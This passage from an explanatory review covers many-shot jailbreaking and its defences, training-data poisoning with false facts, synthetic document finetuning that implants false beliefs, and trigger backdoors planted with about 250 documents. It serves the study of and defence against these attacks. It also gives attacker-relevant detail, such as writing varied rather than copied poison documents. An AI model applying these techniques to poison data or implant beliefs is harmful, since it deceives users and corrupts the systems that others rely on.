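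The attacks used up to 48 shots from four datasets. At the maximum length, the original model was highly vulnerable, but finetuning almost eliminated harmful responses. Sanitization alone was enough in three of the four datasets. With both defences, extra shots in three datasets either had no effect on the likelihood of a harmful response or made it slightly less likely. The model could still learn from harmless examples and refused fewer harmless requests than before.

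This seems to contradict Anil and colleagues, who found that even targeted finetuning did not change the exponent. The difference may lie in the length of the training attacks. In their supervised experiment, Anil and colleagues trained on attacks of up to ten shots and tested with up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks at least as long as those in their tests. Ackerman and Panickssery's model may have learned to resist attacks of familiar lengths without losing the underlying tendency. In the fourth dataset, finetuning still seems only to delay the attack, since the model still moved towards compliance as the number of shots grew. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work there at around 256 shots, in a prompt about four times as long as the model could take in their setup.

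Giving a model more time to reason is a different defence, which requires no training against the attack. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, mostly on mathematics. The models had to solve a problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker filled with many examples of wrong answers. The attacker tried to make the models answer 42 every time, add one to the right answer, or multiply it by seven. The attack's success rate generally fell as the models used more computation for reasoning, in many cases towards zero, although a little reasoning sometimes helped the attacker.

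These mathematics tasks are a clear case of a model's behaviour changing without its beliefs changing. A model that answers 42 to a simple addition has probably not come to believe that the sum is 42, and more reasoning gives it a chance to work out the answer and notice that it was told to ignore the examples. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule, but it helped less reliably with real misuse requests, where the rule is often missing or too vague to settle whether a reply is allowed. Some attacks also used wordings that kept working however long the model reasoned.

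### Newer models

Newer models resist the basic attack better than those of 2023, but it still sometimes works. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of shots from 32 to 256, success rates rose to 10.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% for DeepSeek-V3 without any added defence. These rates are far below Claude 2.0's, though the comparison is rough because the requests and the judging differed. They also apply only to this attack; others, spread over several turns of conversation, succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o in 46% to 100% of cases.

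The newest models in these tests date from 2025, so the results don't establish how the leading models of late 2026 would respond. They also don't show whether the newer models have a smaller exponent, a higher floor or just a larger C, since a success rate of about 10% at 256 shots fits all three. With a smaller exponent, the attack would still grow stronger in longer prompts, but more slowly, and only a floor would limit it. Distinguishing these possibilities would require developers to publish the probability of harmful responses at many prompt lengths, as Anil and colleagues did for 2023 models.

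## Continued training on false versions of known facts

Developers often update a finished language model by training it further on new raw text, a step called continual pretraining. A false claim repeated in that text can change the model's weights, so its effect can last beyond a single prompt. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested whether such repetition can replace facts a model has already learned. They used the illusory truth effect as an analogy and, following Fazio's work with people, drew facts from a standard set of general-knowledge questions.

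### Fifty-two facts in four mixtures

Churina and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on data containing only texts about 52 facts. Each fact had one correct answer and one fixed false answer, such as Paris and Marseille for the capital of France. The texts imitated social media posts, encyclopedia entries, news reports, forum posts and academic prose, so each claim appeared in varied documents rather than as an identical string.

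The poison ratio is the share of these texts that gave the false answer. After training, the researchers questioned the models in several formats and counted each answer as correct, false or ambiguous (matching neither version). For the 3-billion-parameter model, they also measured the difference in log-likelihood between the first tokens of the correct and false answers, reported here as the log odds of the correct answer.

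| Poison ratio | False answers, all four models | Average log odds of the correct answer, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 0.5 | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | above 55% | −4.5 |
| 1.0 | above 55% | −7.3 |

The paper's abstract gives a rate of "over 55%" for ratios from 0.5 to 1.0, but in the detailed results the rate exceeds 55% only at 0.9 and 1.0. At 0.5, with equal numbers of true and false texts, the rate is about half that. The average log odds at 0.5 still favour the false answer, perhaps because a few strongly reversed facts pull the average down.

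### How many copies, and what share

When one text in ten was false (a ratio of 0.1), the 3B model gave far more correct answers than false ones, even though it had read the false versions many times. It trained for 11,310 steps with four texts in each, so if the facts appeared equally often, it read about 87 false texts and 780 true ones per fact. At the end of training, 8% of its answers were false and 64% were correct.

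In the run with only false texts, the same model had read about 89 false texts per fact after 1,161 steps, almost the same number as in the other run, but its average log odds were −4.8 instead of +3 to +4. The 780 true texts are the most likely reason for the opposite results, although this compares the end of one run with an early point in the other.

The training objective explains why the share matters. Suppose a fraction ρ of the texts gives the false answer, and the model assigns probability q to that answer and 1 − q to the true one. Its average training loss is then:

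loss = −ρ log q − (1 − ρ) log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q equals ρ. A model that fitted the data perfectly would therefore have log odds of +2.2 at a ratio of 0.1, zero at 0.5 and −2.2 at 0.9, however many texts it was trained on. The number of texts still matters because it determines how far training moves the model from its starting point, which here was usually a preference for the true answer. The measured values follow the same order but are more extreme.

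Churina's design cannot fully separate the effect of the number of false texts from the effect of their share, because each increase in the poison ratio added false texts and removed true ones. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) kept the true texts. They trained two small Qwen models on 465 true statements about each country's capital and added false ones for some countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 500 false statements, 52% of the total, each model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. With 1,000, or 68%, both models always preferred the false one. But the number and share of false statements still rose together. A cleaner test would keep the share fixed and increase the number, for example by comparing 50 false and 450 true texts with 500 false and 4,500 true ones.

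### Abrupt flips and ambiguous answers

Churina and colleagues saved copies of the models during training and found that the models' preferences often stayed level for a long time, then changed quickly. When all the texts were false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 steps, or 77 texts per fact. They suggest that a false association stays hidden until exposure reaches a critical level.

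Churina's method of counting preferences could make a gradual change look sudden. If the log odds of a fact fall steadily from +3 to −3, the preferred answer changes only when they cross zero. In Tian and Rizoiu's smallest model, the facts that survived 500 false statements had an average margin of only 0.15 per token in favour of the truth, compared with 18.4 after matching training on true statements. These facts had almost flipped, but a test that recorded only the preferred answer would have shown no change. Plotting the log odds of each fact throughout Churina's training runs would show whether the underlying change was also sudden.

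Churina and colleagues conclude that the false answer replaced the true one instead of making the models less certain, because the share of ambiguous answers stayed at roughly 25% to 35% whatever the poison ratio. The strongly negative log odds at high poison ratios are better evidence of replacement. "Ambiguous" covers any answer that matched neither version, including failures to follow the format. For example, one model replied "The answer is 42" to a question about the object that hockey players hit, even before the false training. A model split 51% to 49% between two answers can also give a clear answer every time, so its uncertainty may not show up as ambiguous answers.

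### Late layers and restored activations

The researchers measured the model's preference between the two answers at each layer to find where it changed, much as Halawi and colleagues did with wrong examples in a prompt. At ratios of 0.5 and above, the 3B model's shift towards the false answer occurred mainly in layers 25 to 36, the last third of the network. On the cheetah question, the model trained on false texts still favoured "cheetah" at layer 24 but strongly favoured "tiger" by the final layer.

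Churina and colleagues suggest that the false training mainly disrupted the final selection of an answer and left the stored knowledge largely intact. The cheetah example fits this, but the results for other facts differed. For example, "okapi" overtook "zebra" as early as layer 9. Across all 52 questions, the average preference in the middle layers was close to zero, which doesn't show that those layers generally still favoured the true answer.

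The researchers also tried activation patching. They gave a clean model and a poisoned one the same question, copied the clean model's activations at the question's last token into one layer of the poisoned model, and then ran the remaining layers. This reversed up to 56.8% of the false preferences and worked best near the end of the network. That pattern is limited evidence that the poisoning acts in the late layers, because activations copied there already contain most of the clean model's work on the answer. The method also requires a clean copy of the model and leaves the poisoned weights unchanged, so it helps diagnose the problem but doesn't repair it.

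They report that stronger false preferences were harder to reverse. However, they also give negative correlations between the original log odds and the gain from patching (−0.74 in the 3B model). Positive log odds mean a preference for the truth, so this implies that gains tended to be larger where the false preference was stronger. A large gain may still be too small to restore the correct answer.

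### Damage from false content and from narrow training

The poisoned models also did worse on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. Repeated training on a narrow set of facts is enough to explain the decline in the 3B model, because a control version trained only on true texts declined about as much. The control's score had fallen by 0.15 to 0.17 by the later stages of training, while the four poisoned 3B models scored 0.12 to 0.16 below the original on average. Churina and colleagues blame the false content because the control seemed to decline less, but their figures do not support this.

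Tian and Rizoiu found a similar pattern in a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training on false capitals lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 4.39 percentage points. But it scored only 0.31 points below a model trained the same way on true capitals, and that difference was not statistically significant. Broad tests may therefore not distinguish a poisoned model from one similarly trained on accurate text.

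It is harder to tell whether the models' beliefs changed as well as their answers. When Churina and colleagues asked poisoned models to explain their answers, some gave fluent but false reasons, for example that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. But the prompt already contained the false answer, so the models may just have continued from it. The models also gave fewer correct answers when asked in Russian, but they gave ambiguous answers more often than the planted one. The false claim may have partly transferred to Russian, or the training may have damaged the models more generally.

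Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a false answer learned in training carries over to a decision. In their game, a fixed program picks a country's capital from eight city cards, using the model's answers to questions such as whether the capital is one of four named cities. After training with 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct questions. But false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with matching training on true statements. The models had learned to complete a sentence about the capital with the false city, but often did not use that answer when asked about the capital in a different way.

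Retraining on correct statements sometimes restored the right answer but not the decisions that depended on it. In another experiment, the researchers replaced true statements with false ones, then trained the Qwen model on correct statements. The true capital again won at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below chance. Models that had never been trained on the false statements scored 88.4% after the same correction. The lasting damage was much smaller when the false statements had been added alongside the true ones, and game accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

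### Scattered errors and consistent errors

Churina's models had already learned most of the facts, so their results don't show whether training favours the truth when true and false versions are equally common. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, while in another all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c.

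Researchers usually test such models by comparing the correct answer with a single wrong one. This can create an apparent preference for truth where none exists. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 50%, exactly its share of the training data, and spreads the rest evenly over ten possible wrong answers. The correct answer then beats each wrong one by 50% to 5%, although the model has only reproduced the mixture it was trained on. Krestnikov instead counts all the wrong answers together:

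share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong answer)]

A model with no preference scores 50% on this measure. With random errors, an 86-million-parameter model scored 59.0%. It would have scored 77.6% if the correct solution had been compared only with the wrong one in the training data, and the correct solution ranked higher in 87.4% of those pairs. With the consistent false rule, the score was 48.8%, which Krestnikov attributes to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. The model therefore modestly favored the truth over random errors, but not over the consistent false rule. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth on the main data even with random errors, although the measure underestimates them.

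The outcome seems to depend on whether the model can predict the error. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share was about 55% to 57% when the wrong answer was chosen at random. It fell to 43% to 45% when one digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, though the correct answer was still more probable than that wrong one. In an exception to the result for consistent rules, the correct share was 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model when a single rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution.

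The original version of the paper argued that models favour truth because a correct system is easier to compress than a more complicated false one. Krestnikov has since withdrawn the claim that this preference grows with the false system's complexity, because the apparent growth came from the pairwise measure.

Churina's false answers are consistent: the planted answer to the cheetah question is always "tiger". Because there is only one false version, the pairwise comparison is much less misleading there. When errors were consistent, Krestnikov's smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs if 60% of the solutions in its data were false, and in 90% if 80% were. An attacker would therefore do better to repeat one false answer than to plant many different ones. If 30% of texts give the right date for an event and the other 70% are split evenly among ten wrong dates, the right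 date is still the most common answer.

### Frequency in ordinary pretraining

Frequency is also linked to recall in ordinary pretraining. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as France and Paris. The logarithm of this count correlated at 0.93 with the probability of correct recall.

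This correlation describes groups of facts, because the model either recalls a single fact or does not. For individual English facts, a cut-off of 108 documents correctly predicted whether the model would recall the fact in 82% of cases. In other languages, similar cut-offs were right in 60% to 84% of cases. Many of the errors in those languages involved rare facts that the model recalled anyway, apparently because it had learned them in English.

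More training on data in the same proportions eventually did little to improve recall. Accuracy in English reached about 80% after 209 billion tokens and barely rose after that, although by 1.7 trillion tokens the model would have seen each fact about eight times as often. These results are observational, however, and Liu and colleagues did not count documents that gave wrong answers.

Repeating the same documents can reduce recall. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 100 Wikipedia pages for 100 passes. Its accuracy on the new facts peaked at 37% to 38% after three to five passes and then fell to between 20% and 23%.

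Whether a model learns a fact also depends on the rest of its training data, even when nothing in that data contradicts the fact. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with biographies of 320,000 invented people. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each one about 3,000 times. Accuracy began to rise steadily only when the biographies' share exceeded 30%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which training devotes to whatever reduces prediction errors most. Larger models needed a smaller share, and repeating fewer biographies more often also helped.

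A planted claim therefore competes with true statements of the same fact and, in a small model, with everything else the model has to learn. This suggests that obscure facts should be easier to overwrite, because a few dozen false documents could outnumber the true ones. Churina and colleagues report the opposite, with well-known facts shifting more than specialised ones. However, they gave every fact a similar amount of new text, which removes the advantage a famous fact would have in ordinary data. A backdoor avoids most of this competition, because ordinary text rarely contains the attacker's trigger phrase.

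## Implanting a false belief with synthetic documents

Tian and Rizoiu's models could often recite a false capital without acting on it. Synthetic document finetuning is meant to change a model more thoroughly, by training it on many machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true. Safety researchers use the method to study how a model behaves when it holds a false belief, for example that nobody is testing it. They can also use it to see how far repeated text can change a model, because they control every document about the claim.

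In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured how deeply models hold such beliefs. One of the false claims they tested was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (232 °C) instead of the usual 350 °F (177 °C).

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

The method has five steps:

1. The starting point is a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. For the cake claim, it includes related advice, such as using frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
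2. A language model lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and thinks of specific documents of each kind.
3. The language model writes the documents, which are about 500 tokens long, then criticises and revises them.
4. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
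5. The target model trains on the mixture in the same way as in its original training, except that the tag does not count towards the loss.

Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, which cost about $80 to generate, and 40,000 web pages. The tag and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated contexts. Without them, a model trained on false trial results for a drug might mention the drug to a user who asked about careers in health policy.

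All the synthetic documents support the false claim, so the poison ratio is 1.0. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the training data also contained many accurate documents about the same subject.

The researchers tested 24 claims and sorted them into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US abandoned its April 2025 tariffs within days |
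| Conceivable earlier events | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Obvious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

The cake claim is in the last grade, although it seems a much smaller error than the claim in the same grade that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places. On most tests, the probability the model gave to the false answer before training explained about 60% of the variation in how well each claim was implanted.

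Slocum and colleagues compared document training with prompting and direct editing of the model's weights, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B and implanting one claim at a time. For prompting, they had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 prompts meant to be as convincing as possible and kept the one that worked best. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which looks for the layer where a model stores a fact and changes its weights so that, for example, "cake baking temperature" leads to 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

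### Using the claim in related tasks

The first test of belief depth checks whether the model uses the cake claim when nobody asks about it directly, as a model that believed the claim would. The researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven, recommend safety procedures for a commercial bakery kitchen, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The last task is the most indirect, since the claim affects the estimate only because hotter ovens should wear out sooner.

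Prompting and document training both led models to use the false claims in such tasks, while direct editing mostly failed. The main exception was practical work, such as writing code, where the models used the obvious falsehoods less often. Some effects extended to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

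Models trained on the synthetic documents also gave the false answer as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, even though the documents were all in English. Churina's smaller models, by contrast, often gave answers in Russian that matched neither version of a fact.

These success rates count only the answers that a separate model judged to fit either the false claim or the truth. The researchers dropped the rest as unclear, and for practical tasks they told the judging model to treat an answer as unclear when in doubt. A high rate therefore means that most of the clear answers fitted the false claim.

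### Survival under challenge

The second test challenged the claim in three ways. In one version, the prompt told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim was true. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns of conversation.

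Prompted models often abandoned their claims under this pressure, which suggests that the prompt had changed their answers without changing their beliefs. Document-trained models mostly kept theirs, and the warning about false training lowered their belief only slightly. Document training was less effective for obvious falsehoods. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When models were given full descriptions of the true and false versions side by side, neither prompting nor document training gave the obvious falsehoods much of an advantage over the true versions.

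A model nevertheless stuck to the cake claim when it reasoned for longer. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six claims including this one, and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. Reasoning for up to about 1,200 tokens made almost no difference. In one example, the model wrote that 350 °F was common advice but still chose 450 °F. Across the six claims, the model changed sides while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer.

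Reasoning for longer helped OpenAI's models resist wrong examples in a prompt. It helps less against a false belief implanted by training on synthetic documents, because that training changes the knowledge the model reasons from.

The debates may have been a weaker test of the false belief than they sound. In the published debate about the Kansas vote, the opponent attacks the false story as inconsistent but never tells the model trained on the synthetic documents that voters rejected the amendment. The model could stick to the claim by explaining away each objection.

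Contrary evidence reduced belief in the false claims more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the document-trained models' belief fell substantially. The original model was about as easily swayed by search results that supported the false claims. Detailed documents in the prompt can therefore override what a model learned in training, whether the documents are true or false.

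### Does the model represent the claim as true?

The third test uses the model's internal activations. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier like the one Lampinen and colleagues used, on true and false statements about unrelated subjects, then applied it to statements about the implanted claims. The cake claim passes only if the probe labels 450 °F as true and 350 °F as false.

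Claims implanted by either prompting or document training usually passed the probe's test, except for the most obvious falsehoods. But the prompted models had abandoned many of these claims when challenged, so passing the test is weak evidence of belief. The probe was more informative when the prompt also warned the model about being trained on falsehoods, because the warning lowered the readings more for prompted claims than for trained ones.

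In a stricter version of the test, the researchers looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They used document training to implant 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not implanted in the test. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. The probe recognised most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about conceivable events before then.

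The obvious falsehoods therefore left a detectable trace, but this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved them. The probe seems to have relied partly on how unexpected a statement was, and the synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. The implanted true facts control for traces of the training method in general, but if their documents expressed less surprise, they would not rule out the possibility that the probe detected surprise rather than disbelief.

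### Repetition or variety

Training on more documents strengthened the implanted beliefs, up to a point. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents, and belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000. Belief in obvious falsehoods kept getting stronger with larger numbers. Churina's models had started to change their answers after far fewer texts per fact, but those models were much smaller and their training data contained no unrelated web pages. Probably no single number of documents works for every model.

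These experiments increased the amount of training and the number of different documents together. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the number of training steps fixed and reduced the number of different documents, so the model read each one more often. For plausible claims, they could use far fewer documents without weakening the belief. Repeating documents was a poorer substitute for using different ones when the claim was obviously false, such as the claim that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment to make reviewers skip code. The model supported this claim in 80% of its answers to open questions after reading 40,000 documents once each, but in only 50% after reading 2,000 documents about 20 times each.

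In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of writing instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of a single description. More variety had little effect on answers to direct questions, but it made models much better at working out the claim's consequences and using it in rough estimates. For example, paraphrases alone can teach a model to answer "450 °F", but they are less likely to affect its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs.

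Belief also rose when the documents stated the claim more clearly and agreed better with the original description. Making them look realistic mattered much less. Replacing invented people and institutions with real, respected ones had no strong effect, and neither did removing them. Source credibility mattered in Schuster's experiments with prompts, but the sources there contradicted each other, while all of Slocum's documents agreed. An experiment in which credible and less credible documents disagreed would better test whether source credibility matters in training.

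Varied documents may work better partly because some of them describe how hotter ovens affect a bakery, so the model can learn those effects directly instead of working them out from the baking temperature. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, provide evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. They trained small Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder than −10 °C. One version of the training data repeated a single statement in two formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences.

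They then asked questions that required the model to use the fact, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The correct answer is no, but lenient marking also accepted an answer that only stated when Zorvathine melts. After training on the repeated statement, scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher with lenient marking than with strict, so the models could often recite a fact they could not use. After varied training, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

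Eight times as much training on the repeated statement did not consistently improve the models' use of the facts. In another test, O'Neill and colleagues used 24 different recall questions and restatements, without any worked examples of the consequences, and the gap still fell from 27.4 to 5.4 points. So different wordings can help a model use a fact even when they don't spell out what follows from it.

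Repeating one statement also damaged the model's other knowledge more than training on varied examples did. The researchers taught a model 20 facts in sequence and then tested it on the first 19. It answered 1% of questions correctly when each fact had been taught by repeating one statement, and 46% when each had been taught with varied examples. In a follow-up experiment, accuracy on an earlier fact depended almost entirely on how the later facts were taught. It was 8% to 9% after ten later facts taught by repetition, and 44% to 48% after ten taught with varied examples.

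The forgetting was incomplete. In the repetition runs, the facts that the model could no longer answer any questions about still had a median of 69% of their log-probability gain from training. About two thirds of the wrong answers about these facts contained something from a fact taught later. However, O'Neill and colleagues did not control the size of the weight changes, which were larger for the repeated statements, so some of the benefit of variety may come from smaller changes.

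### When identical copies stop helping

Too many identical copies can also make a model worse at answering questions about the text. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, trained models on scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports published after the models' original training data was collected. In one experiment, they trained OLMo-2-7B repeatedly on six such documents. Its performance on questions that required inference improved for about 20 exposures, levelled off, and then fell sharply. When the training rotated through each original document and nine paraphrases of it, performance kept improving until about 40 exposures.

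This collapse happened when the model processed 64 passages at each training step. With 256 passages, most of them unrelated text, the identical copies did nearly as well as the paraphrases. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra unrelated text keeps the model from fitting the repeated wording too closely. The limit of 20 exposures is therefore unlikely to apply to ordinary pretraining, where the copies of a planted document would be mixed with much more unrelated text.

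Rewriting the material in different forms helped even with large training steps. Lee and colleagues turned each document into a blog post, a textbook chapter, and questions with answers. They then resumed OLMo-2-7B's original training for 100 steps of 1,024 passages each. The table shows the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions after four kinds of training, all of which used about the same amount of text about each document.

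| Training text | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and rewritten forms | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Rewritten forms only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model learned stated facts best without seeing the original documents. The rewritten forms contained the exact words of the answers less often than the originals or the paraphrases did, so the model was not just memorising more copies of the answers. Rewriting gave the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, little advantage, but the benefit grew with model size.

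Lee and colleagues studied accurate new information that did not contradict what the models had already learned, so their results support the general point about variety but don't show how easily a false claim would replace a true one. Their results and those of Slocum and O'Neill suggest that an attacker would do better to write many different documents than to copy one. Deleting exact duplicates also wouldn't remove varied documents.

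### Training a model to believe whatever a tag contains

Document training normally requires a new training run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that would believe any fact placed between special markers in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false facts and put the relevant fact in a tag before each document. The training loss was:

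loss = −Σ log p(next token | tagged fact, earlier tokens in the document)

Ordinary document training doesn't supply the claim in a tag, so the model has to store it in its weights. Here the model can read the claim in the prompt, and it learns to write as though whatever is in the tag were true. To test this, the researchers put claims in the tag that had not appeared in training. They counted a response as showing belief if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt as its source, including in its written reasoning.

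On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B met this standard for unseen facts at a rate of 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 different facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. Each test fact appeared only once, in the tag, and the model had no documents about it.

Sutradhar and Roger used 100 documents per fact, so the number of documents rose with the number of facts. A smaller experiment suggests that the variety of facts mattered more than the number of documents. With 40 training facts, increasing the documents per fact from one to 100 raised belief in unseen facts from 0.21 to 0.28, and 500 documents per fact raised it only to 0.32. That last run used 20,000 documents, twice as many as the 100-fact run that reached 0.65, although the two experiments used different test facts.

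The beliefs were weaker when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger had a user say twice that reliable sources contradicted the fact. A model trained on 1,025 facts still asserted the tagged fact after both objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Further training that rewarded the model for using a fact without citing the prompt raised the 47% to 55%. Models trained on documents about one particular fact were more likely to keep asserting it. The reward also makes the main measure harder to trust, because a model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more strongly.

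The researchers looked for hidden disbelief by translating activations in the model's middle layers into words and counting terms such as "false" and "mistaken". The original model scored 0.534 on this measure just after a false fact in the tag, compared with 0.007 after a true one. The trained model scored 0.013 after false facts and 0.010 after true ones, so it showed almost no sign of treating them differently. But the training also lowered the score for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, from 1.74 to about 0.3, so the model may have become less likely to detect falsehoods anywhere in its prompt.

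The method has so far worked less well on a larger model and on facts from other sources. Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of unseen facts but usually cited the prompt, and its rate of belief without citation was at most 0.2. Most test facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, Qwen3-8B's rate of belief without citation started lower but rose from about 0.16 after training on 100 facts to about 0.6 after 4,000.

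Even where the method works, belief in a particular fact doesn't last. With Sutradhar and Roger's training settings, the model was no more likely than before to believe a fact once they removed it from the tag. Ordinary document training had a more lasting side effect, which was to make models more likely to treat invented things as real. The researchers asked 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact, whether the "Ondari River" and other invented things were real. The average probability of "real" was 34%, compared with less than 1% for the original model and 12% for the model trained with tags.

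## Poisoning with a fixed number of documents

Slocum's models usually began to believe an implanted claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed only about 250 to plant a backdoor, a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when a chosen trigger phrase is present. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

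### 250 documents at every size

Each poisoned document started as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after the trigger phrase, to teach models to write normally until the phrase appeared and then produce nonsense. Souly and colleagues scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models, each trained on between 6 and 260 billion tokens.

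The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, while 100 documents were not enough.

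The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

In the runs with half and twice the data, where only the amount of clean text changed, the backdoor worked about equally well. This helps to rule out the explanation that larger models, which learn more from each example, cancelled out the dilution by clean text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. When they resumed training Pythia-6.9B, an open model, with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

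The amount of clean data also mattered little in finetuning. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5-turbo learned the language switch whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. According to the formula Souly and colleagues fitted to these results, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples for the larger dataset.

### Why a false claim might be harder to plant

A model that produces gibberish after a trigger has not come to believe anything, because gibberish contains no claim. False beliefs may also need more repetition than backdoors, because they have to compete with true statements and backdoors mostly don't.

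On this argument, the success of poisoning depends on the poison ratio among the texts about one fact, which can be high even when poisoned documents are a tiny part of the whole training set. For a backdoor, the equivalent ratio is 100% however much clean text the developer adds, because every text containing the trigger comes from the attacker. For a false claim, suppose an attacker plants 250 documents and the training data contains 100 true ones, so the ratio is 71%. If the developer collects 20 times as much ordinary text, the true documents increase to 2,000 and the ratio falls to 11%. The attacker would then need 5,000 documents to bring it back to 71%.

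If this argument is right, a fixed number of documents should be enough to implant backdoors and false claims about obscure subjects, but not false claims about famous ones. The continued training experiments with capital cities are consistent with this prediction but don't confirm it, because the number and share of false statements rose together.

### Preferences and false facts planted in pretraining

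Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted preferences that don't depend on a trigger. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text that included short comments favouring one company over another, such as Citroen over Renault. The comments made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. For each of three company pairs, they used 40 texts for poisoning and kept 20 for testing. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to text favouring the promoted company than to the same text with the names swapped.

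The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models trained on more poisoned text at the same share of poisoned data. This allows comparisons between models that trained on similar amounts of poisoned text at shares that differ tenfold. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the models' preference for the attacker's company before any chatbot training.

| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Smaller model, higher share | Larger model, a tenth of that share |
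|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 65M at 0.01%: +9.5 | 709M at 0.001%: +11.1 |
| 560,000 | 150M at 0.01%: +16.0 | 1.3B at 0.001%: +11.2 |
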